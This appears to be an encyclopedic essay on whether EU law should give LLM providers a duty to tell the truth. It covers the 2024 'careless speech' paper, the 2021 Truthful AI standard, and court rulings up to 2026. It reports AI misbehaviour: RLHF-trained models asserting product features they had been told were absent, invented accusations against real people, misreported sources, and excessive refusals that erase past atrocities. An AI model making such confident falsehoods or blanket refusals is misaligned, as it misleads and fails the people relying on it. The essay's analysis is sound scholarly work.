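# Careless speech: should providers of large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?

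## What careless speech is and what harm it is said to do

Careless speech is a plausible, confident answer from a large language model, the type of text-generating system behind ChatGPT and Gemini, that is subtly wrong or incomplete. The term in this sense comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, three researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), they argued that such answers do a distinct harm because they gradually erode what a society knows. They asked whether the law requires providers, the companies that build and offer the models, to address this harm. They looked for truth duties, meaning any legal obligations to say what is true or to take care that it is true. They found only scattered ones in European Union law and proposed a new duty to minimise careless speech.

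The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the EU's institutions, and its member states when they carry out EU law. The European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty with its own court in Strasbourg, binds the states that signed it. Neither normally binds private companies directly. When a right does bind private parties against each other, lawyers call this horizontal effect. An EU regulation applies in every member state as it stands, while a directive sets goals that each state has to write into its own law, so the resulting rules can differ between countries.

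### How a language model comes by its answers

Engineers first train a language model to estimate which words are likely to come next in a text. They use an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, that includes reliable reference works as well as jokes, fiction, opinions and mistakes. Nobody checks all of it for truth. In a second stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or rank the model's answers. Their ratings train a scoring system, and the company then tunes the model to produce answers that score well.

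Wachter and colleagues trace much of the problem to the first stage. A statement that appears often in the training text is more likely to appear in an answer, a tendency they call "common token bias", a term from earlier work. This produces right answers when the common statement is correct, but it makes errors more likely when the common statement is a popular misconception, the matter is disputed, or the facts have changed recently. The account is simplified, because a model estimates the next word from all the text before it, so a precise question can bring up a rare fact, and the second stage shifts the odds again. It still seems a reasonable rough guide to where errors will cluster.

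Human feedback does tend to weed out obvious falsehoods, but raters cannot judge truth beyond what they know, as Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell pointed out in *To protect science we must use LLMs as zero-shot translators*, a 2023 article in Nature Human Behaviour. They reward what sounds human and useful. Studies cited in the 2024 paper found that raters also prefer assertive answers and answers that agree with what they already believe. In *Large Language Models pose a risk to society and need tighter regulation*, the University of Oxford's announcement of the 2024 paper, Russell called the apparent truthfulness of the output a "happy statistical accident".

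A hallucination is a statement or reference that a model has invented and presents as fact. Ground truth is the reference data or sources used to judge whether a model's answers are correct. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) notes that machine learning usually defines ground truth by function, in reference to some set of data, without addressing philosophers' disputes about truth. A model can therefore score well against its ground truth and still be wrong about the world if the data are wrong.

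### From bullshit to careless speech

The idea of careless speech derives from a philosophical account of bullshit in Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (2005). Frankfurt develops the account from an anecdote about Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose friend Fania Pascal told him, just after having her tonsils out, that she felt like a dog that has been run over. Wittgenstein was disgusted because she had no idea what such a dog feels like. In Frankfurt's view, her fault was that she wasn't trying to get it right, which is different from making a mistake, even a careless one. He takes this indifference to how things really are as the essence of bullshit, so bullshit can be true by luck. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter ignores it, which is why Frankfurt thought bullshit was the greater enemy of truth.

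Hyvönen (2018) had already used the phrase "careless speech" in political theory. *Careless Speech* compared facts to public infrastructure, because people with opposed opinions need some shared facts to disagree about the same thing. Hyvönen took from Hannah Arendt the idea that this common world needs care. In a summary for the website E-IR, he described the careless speaker as someone who refuses that care, says things that anyone could check and find false, and leaves it unclear whether he means them. One of his examples is the Trump administration's dispute over the size of the inauguration crowd. The opposite of careless speech is Michel Foucault's "fearless speech", which means telling the truth at personal risk. Hyvönen also distinguished careless speech from Frankfurt's concept of bullshit. Bullshitters of the public-relations kind craft their material and want to persuade, whereas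 the careless speaker wants to attract attention and cause confusion.

Wachter and colleagues keep Hyvönen's worry about shared facts but don't attribute the same motive to providers, who presumably want their products to be persuasive and helpful and have no plan to halt democratic debate.

The nearest source is their own 2023 article, which already named subtle inaccuracy as the main danger to science, ahead of obvious hallucination. It did not yet use the term "careless speech", and it left the remedy mostly to users, who would give the model a vetted source and ask it only to recast the material. The article calls this "zero-shot translation". A year later the same three people called for the law to put the burden on the provider.

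*ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) calls the output of large language models bullshit. It separates "hard" bullshit, which involves an attempt to deceive, from "soft" bullshit, which involves only indifference to truth. Wachter and colleagues hold that the word, as Frankfurt uses it, fits only a raw text predictor. Providers fine-tune commercial models, train them on human feedback and add restrictions known as guardrails. Some of these measures push the models towards truth, so the models are not wholly indifferent to it.

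Setting Frankfurt aside is one of the weaker steps in the paper. The paper also says that human feedback favours rhetoric over truth, and later evidence supports that remark better than it supports the reason given for setting him aside. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated shop in which an assistant advises a customer who wants a certain product feature. The researchers either told the assistant whether the feature was present or absent, or left this unspecified. Before training on human feedback, Llama-3-8b, a small open model from Meta, claimed the feature was present in 20.9% of cases where it had no information and in 11.8% of cases where it had been told the feature was absent. After the training, the figures were 84.5% and 67.9%.

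They also compared what the model claimed with what it "believed", meaning the probability it gave to a statement in a multiple-choice question. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between belief and claim. It is near 0 when claims follow beliefs or reliably invert them, as a liar's would, and near 1 when the two are unrelated. Liang and colleagues concluded that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth, more than confused about it. These were small models, and the training aimed at immediate customer satisfaction, so a provider that pays raters to check facts might get a different result. Still, training on human feedback evidently does not automatically produce a concern for truth. *The Polite Liar* (2025) similarly argues, on philosophical grounds, that the training rewards fluency and that Frankfurt's notion still describes the outcome.

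The label may not matter much for a legal duty, because a court can ask whether a company took enough care without first deciding whether its model was indifferent to truth.

The boundaries between careless speech and neighbouring legal categories matter more. EU policy defines disinformation as false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive or to secure a gain, and which may cause public harm. Careless speech involves no such intention, so the two are easy to distinguish. Misinformation is harder to separate, because the EU defines it as false or misleading content that people share without harmful intent, which also describes much careless speech. Wachter and colleagues point to differences of degree. The falsehoods in careless speech are smaller and the harm is slower, while EU policy on misinformation has mostly focused on elections, the Covid-19 pandemic and foreign propaganda.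 Answers that are true but one-sided or unsourced clearly fall outside misinformation.

A defamation claim requires a person whose reputation was harmed. ChatGPT caused that kind of harm when it made up reports that a real law professor had committed sexual harassment, and the law has long had a remedy for it. A slanted summary of moral philosophy harms no particular person's reputation, so nobody can sue for defamation over it.

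### The definition and an example

Wachter and colleagues define careless speech by its form and its content. In form, the text must answer a factual prompt, including one that only partly depends on facts. Someone who asks for the best way to cook a steak, for example, is partly asking about real cooking techniques. The answer must also come across as authoritative, objective or correct. The provider need not have vouched for it if an average user would reasonably take it as true. An answer that makes factual claims without expressing doubt will normally meet this requirement.

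On the side of content there are seven defects, and one is enough:

- The answer contains a factual error or an invented fact. ChatGPT 3.5, for instance, got the birthplace of one of the paper's own authors wrong.
- It draws only or mainly on one viewpoint or school of thought, above all where a well-known debate has several. Western theories in philosophy are the paper's example.
- It is correct as far as it goes but leaves out context that a reader needs in order to interpret it.
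- It gives no signal of uncertainty, in words or numbers, for example where the training data hold few relevant sources or where the model's answers vary over time.
- It gives no sources for its factual claims, although the prompt asked for factual information.
- Its references do not come from the texts they name. A model without access to sources recombines bibliographies from its training data, and some of the entries may not exist.
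- It misreports a source that it did retrieve. In December 2023 Microsoft's Bing explained why Boris Johnson had been indicted, which he never was, and linked to a general Financial Times story about his troubles and Donald Trump's.

On 1 October 2023, Mittelstadt and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 to summarise the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main law on personal data. The summary wrongly said that processing personal data requires explicit consent. Consent is only one of several legal bases. An employer running a payroll can rely on the employment contract, and a bank keeping records for the tax authorities can rely on a legal obligation. The mistake is easy to believe, partly because the regulation does list explicit consent as one of the grounds for handling especially sensitive data, such as health records, and partly because web users have clicked through many consent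 banners. A data protection lawyer would spot the error at once, but the owner of a small firm, who is much more likely to ask, would probably conclude that the firm needs a signed form from every customer.

The answer passes the test of form and has the first defect on the list, but nothing about it looks wrong. Mittelstadt and colleagues then gave the same model vetted facts from the UK data protection regulator and asked it to summarize them. This time the model correctly described consent as one basis among many.

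### Two harms, one immediate and one slow

The owner of that firm has suffered what Wachter and colleagues call the harm of being misinformed. It occurs as soon as someone forms a false belief from a careless answer. Wachter and colleagues leave any resulting loss of money or reputation to existing law.

The other harm is a collective one, the gradual erosion of shared knowledge and of the habits people use to test claims. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* had already listed a loss of shared trust among the possible results of false output. The 2024 paper added an emphasis on small errors and a set of predictions about how they would accumulate, which other researchers have since begun to test. The paper stated that a full accounting was impossible at that stage.

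One predicted harm is homogenisation, a narrowing of the range of views and accounts in circulation. If many people take their questions to a few models, and those models favour the most common version of events, fewer readers will see minority versions. People will then write new text with the models' help, later models will train on it, and the common version will become more common still, even if nobody intends this. The people most exposed are those whose history was poorly recorded to begin with.

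Guardrails could make this worse. Providers add them to keep hateful or toxic text out of answers, but a model that declines to discuss a genocide, or past violence against an ethnic group, in effect removes the event from history for its users. Wachter and colleagues compare this to *damnatio memoriae*, the ancient punishment in which rulers had a disgraced person's name and face struck from inscriptions, statues and coins. In the University of Oxford announcement, Mittelstadt also raised a political worry, that a few large companies end up deciding which topics are off limits and which sources are reliable. The concern is serious, but it does not fit the definition of careless speech well. A bare refusal is a side effect of guardrails and makes no factual claim that a reader could take as true, so it is hard to see how it counts as careless speech.

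Models' errors can also return through their training data. In 2024, people were already using cheap generated text as filler to attract search engines and to write posts for automated social media accounts. Some of this text ends up in the next round of training. Wachter and colleagues cite experiments in which image generators deteriorated after repeated training on a mixture of real images and their own output, and they expected text models to deteriorate similarly. A more concrete case comes from programming, where models sometimes invent the same non-existent software package repeatedly, which lets an attacker publish malicious code under that name and wait for people to install it.

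Their main example is the Scots-language edition of Wikipedia. An American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote much of it by replacing English words one at a time using a dictionary, while keeping the English sentence structure. Few people read the pages, so few objected, and the result made Scots, a distinct language, look like accented English. Developers of language models favour Wikipedia as a source of training text. When the authors asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots in January 2024, it replied in accented English.

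The story illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence for it. A person did the original damage without a language model, and ChatGPT's answer would look much the same if the model had learned its comic Scots elsewhere on the web. The case does show that a trusted public source can stay wrong for a long time when few competent readers look at it. A fluent model makes that kind of error easier to produce and harder for a non-expert to notice.

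### How much the definition covers

Wachter and colleagues give a question about the year of President Kennedy's assassination as an example of an explicit factual prompt. If a model replies "1963", the reply is correct, complete and undisputed, but it cites no source. It therefore has the fifth defect and, on a literal reading, is careless speech. Almost any short answer would have the same defect, as would most of what a good teacher says in class. The defect of missing context is narrower because it covers only vital context, but people will differ about what is vital. The argument relies heavily on subtlety, but the definition does not require it, so the invented indictment of Boris Johnson counts as careless speech just as the slip about consent does.

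The paper says that language models inevitably produce careless speech because of their design. The definition is so broad that this claim is nearly beyond dispute, but for the same reason it gives little indication of how often anyone is misled. The list of defects also doesn't rank them by seriousness, so an unsourced true statement and an invented court case each count once. A provider could avoid the fourth and fifth defects by adding a link and a note of caution to every reply, without making any statement more accurate, although bad links would fall under the sixth and seventh.

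The theory of truth behind the definition is its best defence. The authors decline to say what truth consists in. They follow the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people establish claims through a discussion in which nobody coerces or deceives, participants are equals, and anyone may raise an objection or ask for grounds. On this view, a missing source is a fault even when the statement is true, because the reader has nothing to question. Providers make this worse by disclosing little about their training data and methods. The theory explains why the list has so much to do with references, doubt and rival views, but it explains the first defect less well. Whether the regulation requires explicit consent depends on its wording, however fair the discussion about it may be. The authors themselves assume that some answers are simply right when they call for providers to align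 their models with ground truth.

Wachter and colleagues also concede, in a footnote, that careless speech is not an objective concept and that observers can justifiably disagree about whether a given answer is an example. This is a bigger problem for a legal concept than for a critical one, though not an insurmountable one, since courts apply contestable standards such as reasonable care every day. But in those cases there is usually an injured person and a particular act to judge, and both are missing from the slow harm that they care about most.

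## The 2024 search for a truth duty in EU law, and the duty proposed

Because a language model cannot hold a legal duty, Wachter and colleagues considered three candidates who could: the people who use a model, the provider of a narrow-purpose product built on one, and the provider of a general-purpose model, such as OpenAI or Meta. Many users already have truth duties through their work. For example, an advertiser is just as liable for a false product claim when ChatGPT writes the copy.

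A duty passes most easily from user to provider when the product does the user's job. A chatbot that decides how urgently patients need care does part of a doctor's job, and the law already makes providers of medical AI show that their systems are safe and clinically effective. But the transfer is not automatic. Judges have used COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program, in sentencing decisions, and its maker does not have to meet the standards of openness and fairness that bind the judges. For general-purpose models, the authors tried a cumulative argument that if a model can work in many sectors that each have a truth duty, the law could perhaps combine those duties into a general one. This does not quite follow. A person who gives medical advice and also writes advertisements has two limited duties, neither of which applies when they talk about history.

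### Rights that mostly bind the state

The 2024 search for truth duties focused mainly on fundamental rights, because these express values that Europeans share and could support a future law. But such rights rarely have horizontal effect, meaning effect between private parties. This effect is direct when one private party can rely on a right against another in court. More often it is indirect. A national court may interpret ordinary law in the light of a right in a dispute between private parties, or a state may have a "positive obligation" to take active steps to protect a right, which it may meet by passing a law that binds companies. In the second case the right is a good reason for a new law, but a parliament still has to write it.

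The table shows what Wachter and colleagues found. Its first five fields come under freedom of expression and information, which Article 11 of the Charter protects.

| Field | Truth duty found | Whom it binds | Could it reach providers, in the authors' view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual expression | No general duty. A speaker may have to prove a statement true if it damages someone's reputation | Speakers whose words infringe another person's rights | No. Careless speech seldom infringes anyone's rights in this way |
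| Access to information | None. States must not block access to public information | States | No. Horizontal effect is doubtful |
| Press | Reliable, impartial information and a range of opinion | States, and through them journalists and media companies | Only if the law classed providers as journalists or press |
| Advertising | Accurate descriptions of goods, and no misleading claims | Advertisers | Plausible for tools that write advertisements, unlikely for general-purpose models |
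| Archives and libraries | Accurate record-keeping and safe custody of records | Archives and libraries, under national law | Yes. The most promising of the expression rights |
| Science | An honest search for knowledge, without fabricated results | Researchers and universities, partly through non-binding texts | Possibly for company laboratories, less clearly for whole companies |
| Education | Objective, critical and pluralistic teaching | States and schools | Conceivable for teaching tools, arguable for general-purpose models |
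| Freedom to conduct a business | None so far, but the law may restrict business in the public interest | Companies, once a legislator imposes a restriction | Yes, though the argument would be difficult on past cases |

The European Court of Human Rights has ruled that people have no right to be spared false content. It has also declined to arbitrate historical fact, with exceptions such as Holocaust denial.

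Treating providers as journalists is probably a less promising route to a truth duty than it looks. European courts define journalism broadly, and the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a man who filmed police officers and posted the video on YouTube could qualify without being a professional. But he sought the status for the protection it offered. A provider classed as a journalist would take on a duty of accuracy but also gain the press's strong protection against interference, which might leave a regulator worse off than before.

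Truth duties in science could reasonably apply to the large AI companies' research laboratories, which publish in leading journals. But Wachter and colleagues point out that a duty on OpenAI's research staff might improve the company's scientific practice without changing ChatGPT.

Archives and libraries were the best fit because people use models to ask factual questions and retrieve knowledge, much as they would use a reference library. The duties of these institutions also match the harms that the authors fear most. National laws require them to keep accurate records and preserve cultural heritage. These laws rest on a "right to know the truth" and a "duty to remember", ideas closely tied to the history of human rights. The authors argue that if models come to fill a similar role, it would be appropriate to expect accurate records and diverse sources from them too.

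The comparison gives limited support for a duty to tell the truth, because archives and libraries do not promise that what they hold is true. An archive does its duty when it keeps a forged letter safe and catalogues it properly, and a library can hold three histories of the same war that contradict one another. Duties of this kind are a good basis for requiring a range of sources and the preservation of minority accounts, but they would be little help against a plain error, such as the false statement about consent in ChatGPT's summary of EU data protection law. They also differ from country to country, because the EU has not harmonised them.

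Article 16 of the Charter, on the freedom to conduct a business, contains no truth duty, but it matters because EU courts have let legislators limit that freedom in the public interest. The courts accepted a requirement that drug companies test medicines for children, and a rule that stopped a seller from marketing wine as "easily digestible". Legislators could in principle justify a law against careless speech in the same way. The authors admit that this would be hard to argue from past cases, since it would mean showing that careless speech poses a risk comparable to public health risks.

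They also hope that private parties could enforce such a duty in court, because the Court of Justice has given Article 16 some horizontal effect. This is the weakest step in the survey. The leading case, *Alemo-Herron*, was about whether a private employer had to grant pay rises agreed in collective bargaining it had no part in, and the employer won. Article 16 is a right of businesses, so applying it between private parties tends to protect the business. It gives a legislator room to create a truth duty, which is useful but much less than a claim that a user could bring.

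Outside fundamental rights law, Wachter and colleagues found no existing duty to tell the truth in four EU instruments on AI, liability and platforms, and only a limited basis for one in a German ruling on Google's autocomplete.

### The duty to minimise careless speech

They therefore proposed a new duty for providers of general-purpose and narrow-purpose models, and of commercial applications derived from them. A provider would have to take steps to align its models with ground truth and design them to draw on plural and representative sources, so that they no longer default to the most frequent statement in the training data. It would report to public institutions and civil society on how it does this. On especially contentious topics it would consult local stakeholders, and the public would take part in the fine-tuning, retraining and building of guardrails that follow. The authors call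 an OpenAI grant programme for designing such consultations a step in the right direction, but they do not want providers alone to oversee the process.

The University of Oxford announcement is more practical. It says truthfulness should rank above persuasiveness, helpfulness and profit. Providers would be open about their training data and the limits of their models, explain how they fine-tune them, and build fact-checking and confidence scores into answers.

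The proposal sets no standard of care, so a provider cannot tell how much minimising is enough. It names no authority to enforce the duty and no sanction for breaking it. The paper mentions that providers could become liable for careless speech but does not specify who could sue or what remedy they would get.

A legislator could not fill in these details later without changing the idea. In the earlier example of the false statement about consent, the provider might breach the duty by giving one such answer, or only by letting its error rate rise above some limit, or only by never having tried to measure that rate. The first version would put almost every provider in breach daily, and the last would require little more than a testing programme.

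The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin makes a similar complaint in *How to ensure AI tells you the truth*, its commentary on the paper. It says the three researchers find the model evaluations and adversarial testing under the EU's AI Act insufficient, but do not make clear what developers would have to do. The firm thinks they mainly want to change developers' incentives, and it concludes that users will ultimately have to develop better habits. The researchers themselves took a similar position in 2023.

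A duty to "minimise" careless speech could also encourage providers to make their models refuse delicate questions. A model that refuses them all produces no careless speech about them, but the authors count silence about past atrocities as a harm. A workable law would need to discourage excessive refusals, perhaps by measuring how many reasonable questions a model still answers.

### Negligent falsehoods, a narrower standard

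Three years earlier, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), most of them also at Oxford, had worked on several of the missing parts in *Truthful AI*. They proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this.

They reached the definition in two steps. Often nobody knows for certain whether a statement is false, so in the first step an evaluator asks how likely it is to be false. The acceptable risk depends on the context, and a claim that is more likely true than not can still fail if the system states it with far more confidence than is warranted. In the second step, to protect developers from impossible demands, the evaluator considers what information the system had and what AI at the time could understand about the subject, but ignores why the system made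 the statement. Minimum standards could then rise as the technology improves.

The paper also distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. A system is truthful if it states only what is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. In practice, "truthful" means rarely wrong, because no system that says much is always right. Evans and colleagues chose truthfulness as the target because it can be checked against the world, whereas it is unclear what a model believes or whether it has beliefs at all. An honesty rule would also reward a developer whose system "believed" a convenient falsehood.

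Certifiers would apply the standard to systems before release, and adjudicators would apply it to challenged statements, using records of what the system had said. Other organisations could test released systems for falsehoods, as consumer bodies test products. Either the developer or whoever instructed the system could be responsible, depending on what caused the failure, which might lead to a penalty or the loss of the system's certificate. Evans and colleagues left open whether industry or the state should run the scheme, and they wanted experiments in small domains first.

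Evans and colleagues could be this specific because they required less. They described a "broad" truthfulness that includes not misleading people with true statements and being open about the limits of one's knowledge, but set it aside as too vague for a standard. Most of the seven defects of careless speech are failures of this broad truthfulness. The false statement about consent might well count as a negligent falsehood, if an adjudicator decided that models of October 2023 could have recognised the mistake. A summary of moral philosophy that covers only Western thinkers but contains no false statements would meet the standard. The 2021 standard is easier to enforce largely because it leaves out homogenisation, the harm that most distinguishes the 2024 proposal. It also has the same problem with silence, because a system can always comply by saying nothing.

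### Objections and replies

Anyone who enforces a truth duty has to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues saw this as a serious danger because political interests could capture the deciding body and use it for censorship or propaganda. Even an honest body might keep the accepted view of a subject from changing. One of their examples is a health agency that wants to use AI in mid-2020 to tell people that Covid-19 is airborne, a claim that was hard to verify at the time. They suggested that the rules should target only egregious untruths, let systems propose alternative theories, and not bind adjudicators closely to precedent.

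Wachter and colleagues reply that no single entity, public or private, should be the sole arbiter of truth. The duty they propose concerns how people investigate, debate and justify claims, and would not impose one authoritative body of knowledge. They could add that the present arrangement is not neutral, because a few companies already make these choices in private.

The reply works for about half of the proposal. A regulator can check whether a provider published its methods, consulted the public and tested its models without ruling on any fact. But to check alignment with ground truth, someone has to choose the reference data, and an official who penalises a provider for departing from it has decided what is true. Courts decide what is true in defamation and advertising cases, but they rule on one disputed fact at a time, with both sides presenting evidence. A standing duty that covers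 every subject would be new. Local consultation is also risky in countries where the government controls the media, a setting that the authors worry about too.

A second objection rests on freedom of expression, since Article 11 protects incorrect statements as well as correct ones. Wachter and colleagues mostly treat the provider's interest as economic, which the public good of truthfulness could outweigh, as environmental protection or public health sometimes does. Evans and colleagues address speech more directly. Their rules would restrict AI systems but not human speech, and a society may reasonably care less about a machine's freedom to say false things than about a person's.

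That seems right for the machine itself, but Article 11 also protects the freedom to receive information, and people increasingly write with these tools. The definition of careless speech covers only factual prompts, so it excludes fiction. A student's request for the strongest case against a wealth tax is harder to classify, because it depends on facts but calls for a one-sided answer.

A similar law would be harder to establish in the United States. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, examined defamation, speech integral to criminal conduct, and wrongful death, and found many obstacles to holding anyone liable for a model's output even in these areas. None of the three amounts to a general duty to strangers to publish accurately. Henderson and colleagues opposed blanket immunity for AI companies, but also cautioned against broad liability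 and preferred rules that encourage specific technical safeguards.

Other American scholars think that existing law can deal with the problem. Lidsky and Daves (2025) argue in *Inevitable Errors* that defamation law has adapted over the last millennium to the printing press, the telegraph and the internet, and must now adapt to the hallucinations of AI models. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues against special laws for new technologies in general. He argues that a company is already liable under defamation law if a defective design caused its model to publish a defamatory statement, or if it learned of the statement and went on publishing it. Special laws, in his view, tend to become outdated and to favour the large firms that help to write them. He gives the example of elevators, which frightened people so much that Minnesota required licensed attendants in cities of more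 than 50,000 people.

Wachter and colleagues could accept nearly all of this, since their complaint is about harm that has no particular victim. Dickinson holds that a person who cannot prove a wrong has no claim. They disagree about whether the law should address diffuse harm to shared knowledge at all, and adapting defamation law will not settle that. But Dickinson's warning about large firms does apply to the proposal, since OpenAI could afford years of reports and public consultations much more easily than a small competitor could.

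Existing law might also help with the missing standard of care. Dickinson describes a test by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI system is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all humans and AI systems doing the same task. For careless speech, the test could compare error rates, but people would first have to agree on what counts as an error.

The most damaging objection to the proposed duty comes from the 2024 paper that proposes it. Liability normally requires a claimant with a provable loss. Wachter and colleagues say that a claimant would find it incredibly difficult to prove fault, causation and damage, even with the provider's technical documents, because the harm is immaterial and builds up over time. Yet they call liability regimes the best and most stringent way to create the duty. If they are right about proof, private lawsuits would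 rarely enforce it.

They come closer to a solution when they compare careless speech to environmental damage, which also builds up without an obvious individual victim. Environmental agencies can set and enforce emission limits without proof that a particular factory caused a particular illness. Evans and colleagues similarly chose to judge statements rather than their effects, because tracing effects takes a lot of work and misses people who never find out that they were deceived. But agencies can measure emissions in tonnes. A regulator could count the errors in a sample of a provider's answers to a fixed set of factual questions, but the paper offers no way to measure the gradual disappearance of minority accounts.

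## Legislation and court rulings on false automated statements, 2013 to 2026

On 14 May 2013, more than nine years before ChatGPT was released, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) ruled on autocomplete, the Google function that suggests how to finish a query as the user types. Wachter and colleagues saw this precedent as the best opening for a legal duty to tell the truth.

### The autocomplete ruling

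The claimants in the BGH's *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013) were R.S. and the company he founded, which sold food supplements and cosmetics. In May 2010 he discovered that Google completed his name with "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud). He said he had no connection with either and that no search result suggested one. The claimants based their case on the personality right, which in German law protects people and organisations against harm to their reputation, including harm from false statements of fact.

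Two courts in Cologne rejected the claim. The appeal court reasoned that a suggestion means only that other people have typed the same words, or that the words appear together somewhere on the web. This was true, so R.S. had to put up with it.

The BGH disagreed about what a suggestion means. People who search for a name expect the suggestions to relate to it, or at least think they might, and Google designs the function to meet that expectation. The software offers the combinations that users have entered most often, because frequent combinations tend to reflect a real connection. A user would therefore gather that R.S. had some factual link to fraud or Scientology. Google was responsible for this message because its own program had analysed the queries and combined the words.

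Because the suggestions were Google's own content, Google could not rely on the hosting exemption, the EU rule that a neutral intermediary is not liable for other people's unlawful content until it learns of it. But the court gave Google much the same protection on other grounds. It regarded building and running such software as legitimate business, and thought that a duty to check every suggestion in advance would make the function impossible or unreasonably hard to operate. Google therefore had to act only once it knew of an infringement, and then had to prevent further infringements of that kind.

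The abstract of the 2024 paper slightly overstates the result by saying that the court held Google liable. The BGH assumed for the appeal that R.S.'s account was true and sent the case back to Cologne, where the judges still had to examine whether Google had breached its duty to check.

Wachter and colleagues understandably liked the Google autocomplete ruling. The court judged autocomplete's output by what users reasonably take from it, even though nobody designed the feature to state facts and it ranks suggestions largely by frequency. Language models also tend to favour frequent statements, and their users expect meaningful answers. Google could not excuse its suggestions by arguing that the software only reflects what people type, so the claim that a model only predicts likely words should not excuse OpenAI. Wachter and colleagues inferred that a provider who learns of a false answer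 would have to correct the model.

They acknowledged that the ruling imposes no duty to check anything before a complaint arrives, and that R.S. succeeded because the suggestions damaged his reputation, which careless speech seldom does. The duty to prevent repetition would also be harder for the provider of a language model to meet. Google can fairly easily block two words from appearing after a name, but a model can repeat a false claim in many different wordings and in reply to unforeseen questions.

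### Four EU instruments

The 2024 paper found no duty to tell the truth in the AI Act. Most of the act deals with high-risk systems, such as those that employers use in recruitment. It also requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, but that rule doesn't cover whether the chatbot's answers are correct. Providers of general-purpose models have to document training and testing, respect copyright and report energy use. Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations must also run evaluations and adversarial tests, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents.

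Wachter and colleagues thought later technical standards might count misinformation as a systemic risk, but doubted that careless speech would qualify. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, supports their doubt. It lists four risks that providers of the most powerful models must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation. A wrong summary of a statute fits none of these. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, but those rules contain no duty to tell the truth.

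The act also does not help someone who wants to sue over a false answer. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich declined to apply it in such a case because the act only lets people complain to a supervisory authority, in addition to any claims they have under other laws (LG München I, 2026).

The new Product Liability Directive, which was still under negotiation when the 2024 paper appeared, treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim can claim compensation for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Non-material losses such as pain and suffering count only if they follow from one of these and national law compensates them. The paper concluded that careless speech would almost always fall outside this list, and the final directive gives no reason to revise that conclusion. Someone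 who fell ill after following a wrong answer about a medicine might try to claim for the illness, but could not claim for the false belief itself.

The proposed AI Liability Directive came closer, because it mentioned violations of fundamental rights and could have allowed compensation for immaterial harm. Wachter and colleagues still expected little from it. A claimant could demand evidence only about high-risk systems, a category that does not include general-purpose models by default. A court could presume a causal link between the provider's fault and the model's output only if the provider had broken a relevant duty, and no duty to produce true answers existed. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The withdrawal weakens Wachter and colleagues' argument more than their low expectations might suggest, because they regarded liability law as the most stringent way to create their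 duty, and this was the only one of the four instruments that might have compensated purely immaterial harm.

The Digital Services Act governs online intermediaries, including platforms and search engines. According to the 2024 paper, providers such as OpenAI would probably fall outside the act, because a company whose model writes the text is hardly a neutral intermediary. They would lose the hosting exemption but also escape the duties of the largest platforms, which include external audits and measures against disinformation. A search engine that builds a model into its results would be worse off, because it would keep its duties under the act and could lose the exemption for whatever the model writes.

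The boundary has become less clear as chatbots have taken on search functions. The Commission can designate a platform or search engine as "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search function in 2025. But designation would not create a duty to tell the truth. The systemic risks listed in the act include illegal content and harm to public health, but the act does not require any service to look for and correct false statements.

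### Data protection and consumer law

Complaints about false answers have since relied on two other bodies of law, which the 2024 paper did not develop as routes to a truth duty. One is the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb relied on this principle in April 2024, when it complained that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI said it could not correct the error. In March 2025 noyb complained on behalf of a Norwegian man after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his children.

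Unlike the autocomplete ruling, the accuracy principle does not depend on harm to a person's reputation, so a wrong date of birth breaches it. On this view, ChatGPT's mistake about the birthplace of one of the 2024 paper's authors could also be a legal matter. But the regulation protects only living individuals, so LG München I refused to apply it to two publishing houses. The regulation also provides no remedy for false statements about history or medicine.

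Under consumer law, an authority can act for consumers in general, without an individual victim. In June 2025 the Italian competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese company DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly enough that its chatbot might hallucinate. The authority closed the case after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings.

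An authority of this kind is probably a better enforcer than a private claimant against the collective harm that worries Wachter and colleagues, but the remedy was weak because a warning does not reduce the number of errors. Their 2024 paper had already compared providers' advertising with their disclaimers. Microsoft promoted Bing as something like a research assistant, while stating in a separate notice that it would sometimes misrepresent the information it found. Wachter and colleagues considered such notices easy to miss. Even a prominent notice gives the same caution about every answer, so it does not help the reader tell a sound answer from a bad one.

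### German rulings on AI answers

In August 2025 the X account of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to a user with a list of German organisations that supposedly relied heavily on state funding. The list included the campaign group Campact, with the claim that a high share of its money came from the federal budget. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. On 23 September the regional court in Hamburg prohibited the statement and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG Hamburg, 2025).

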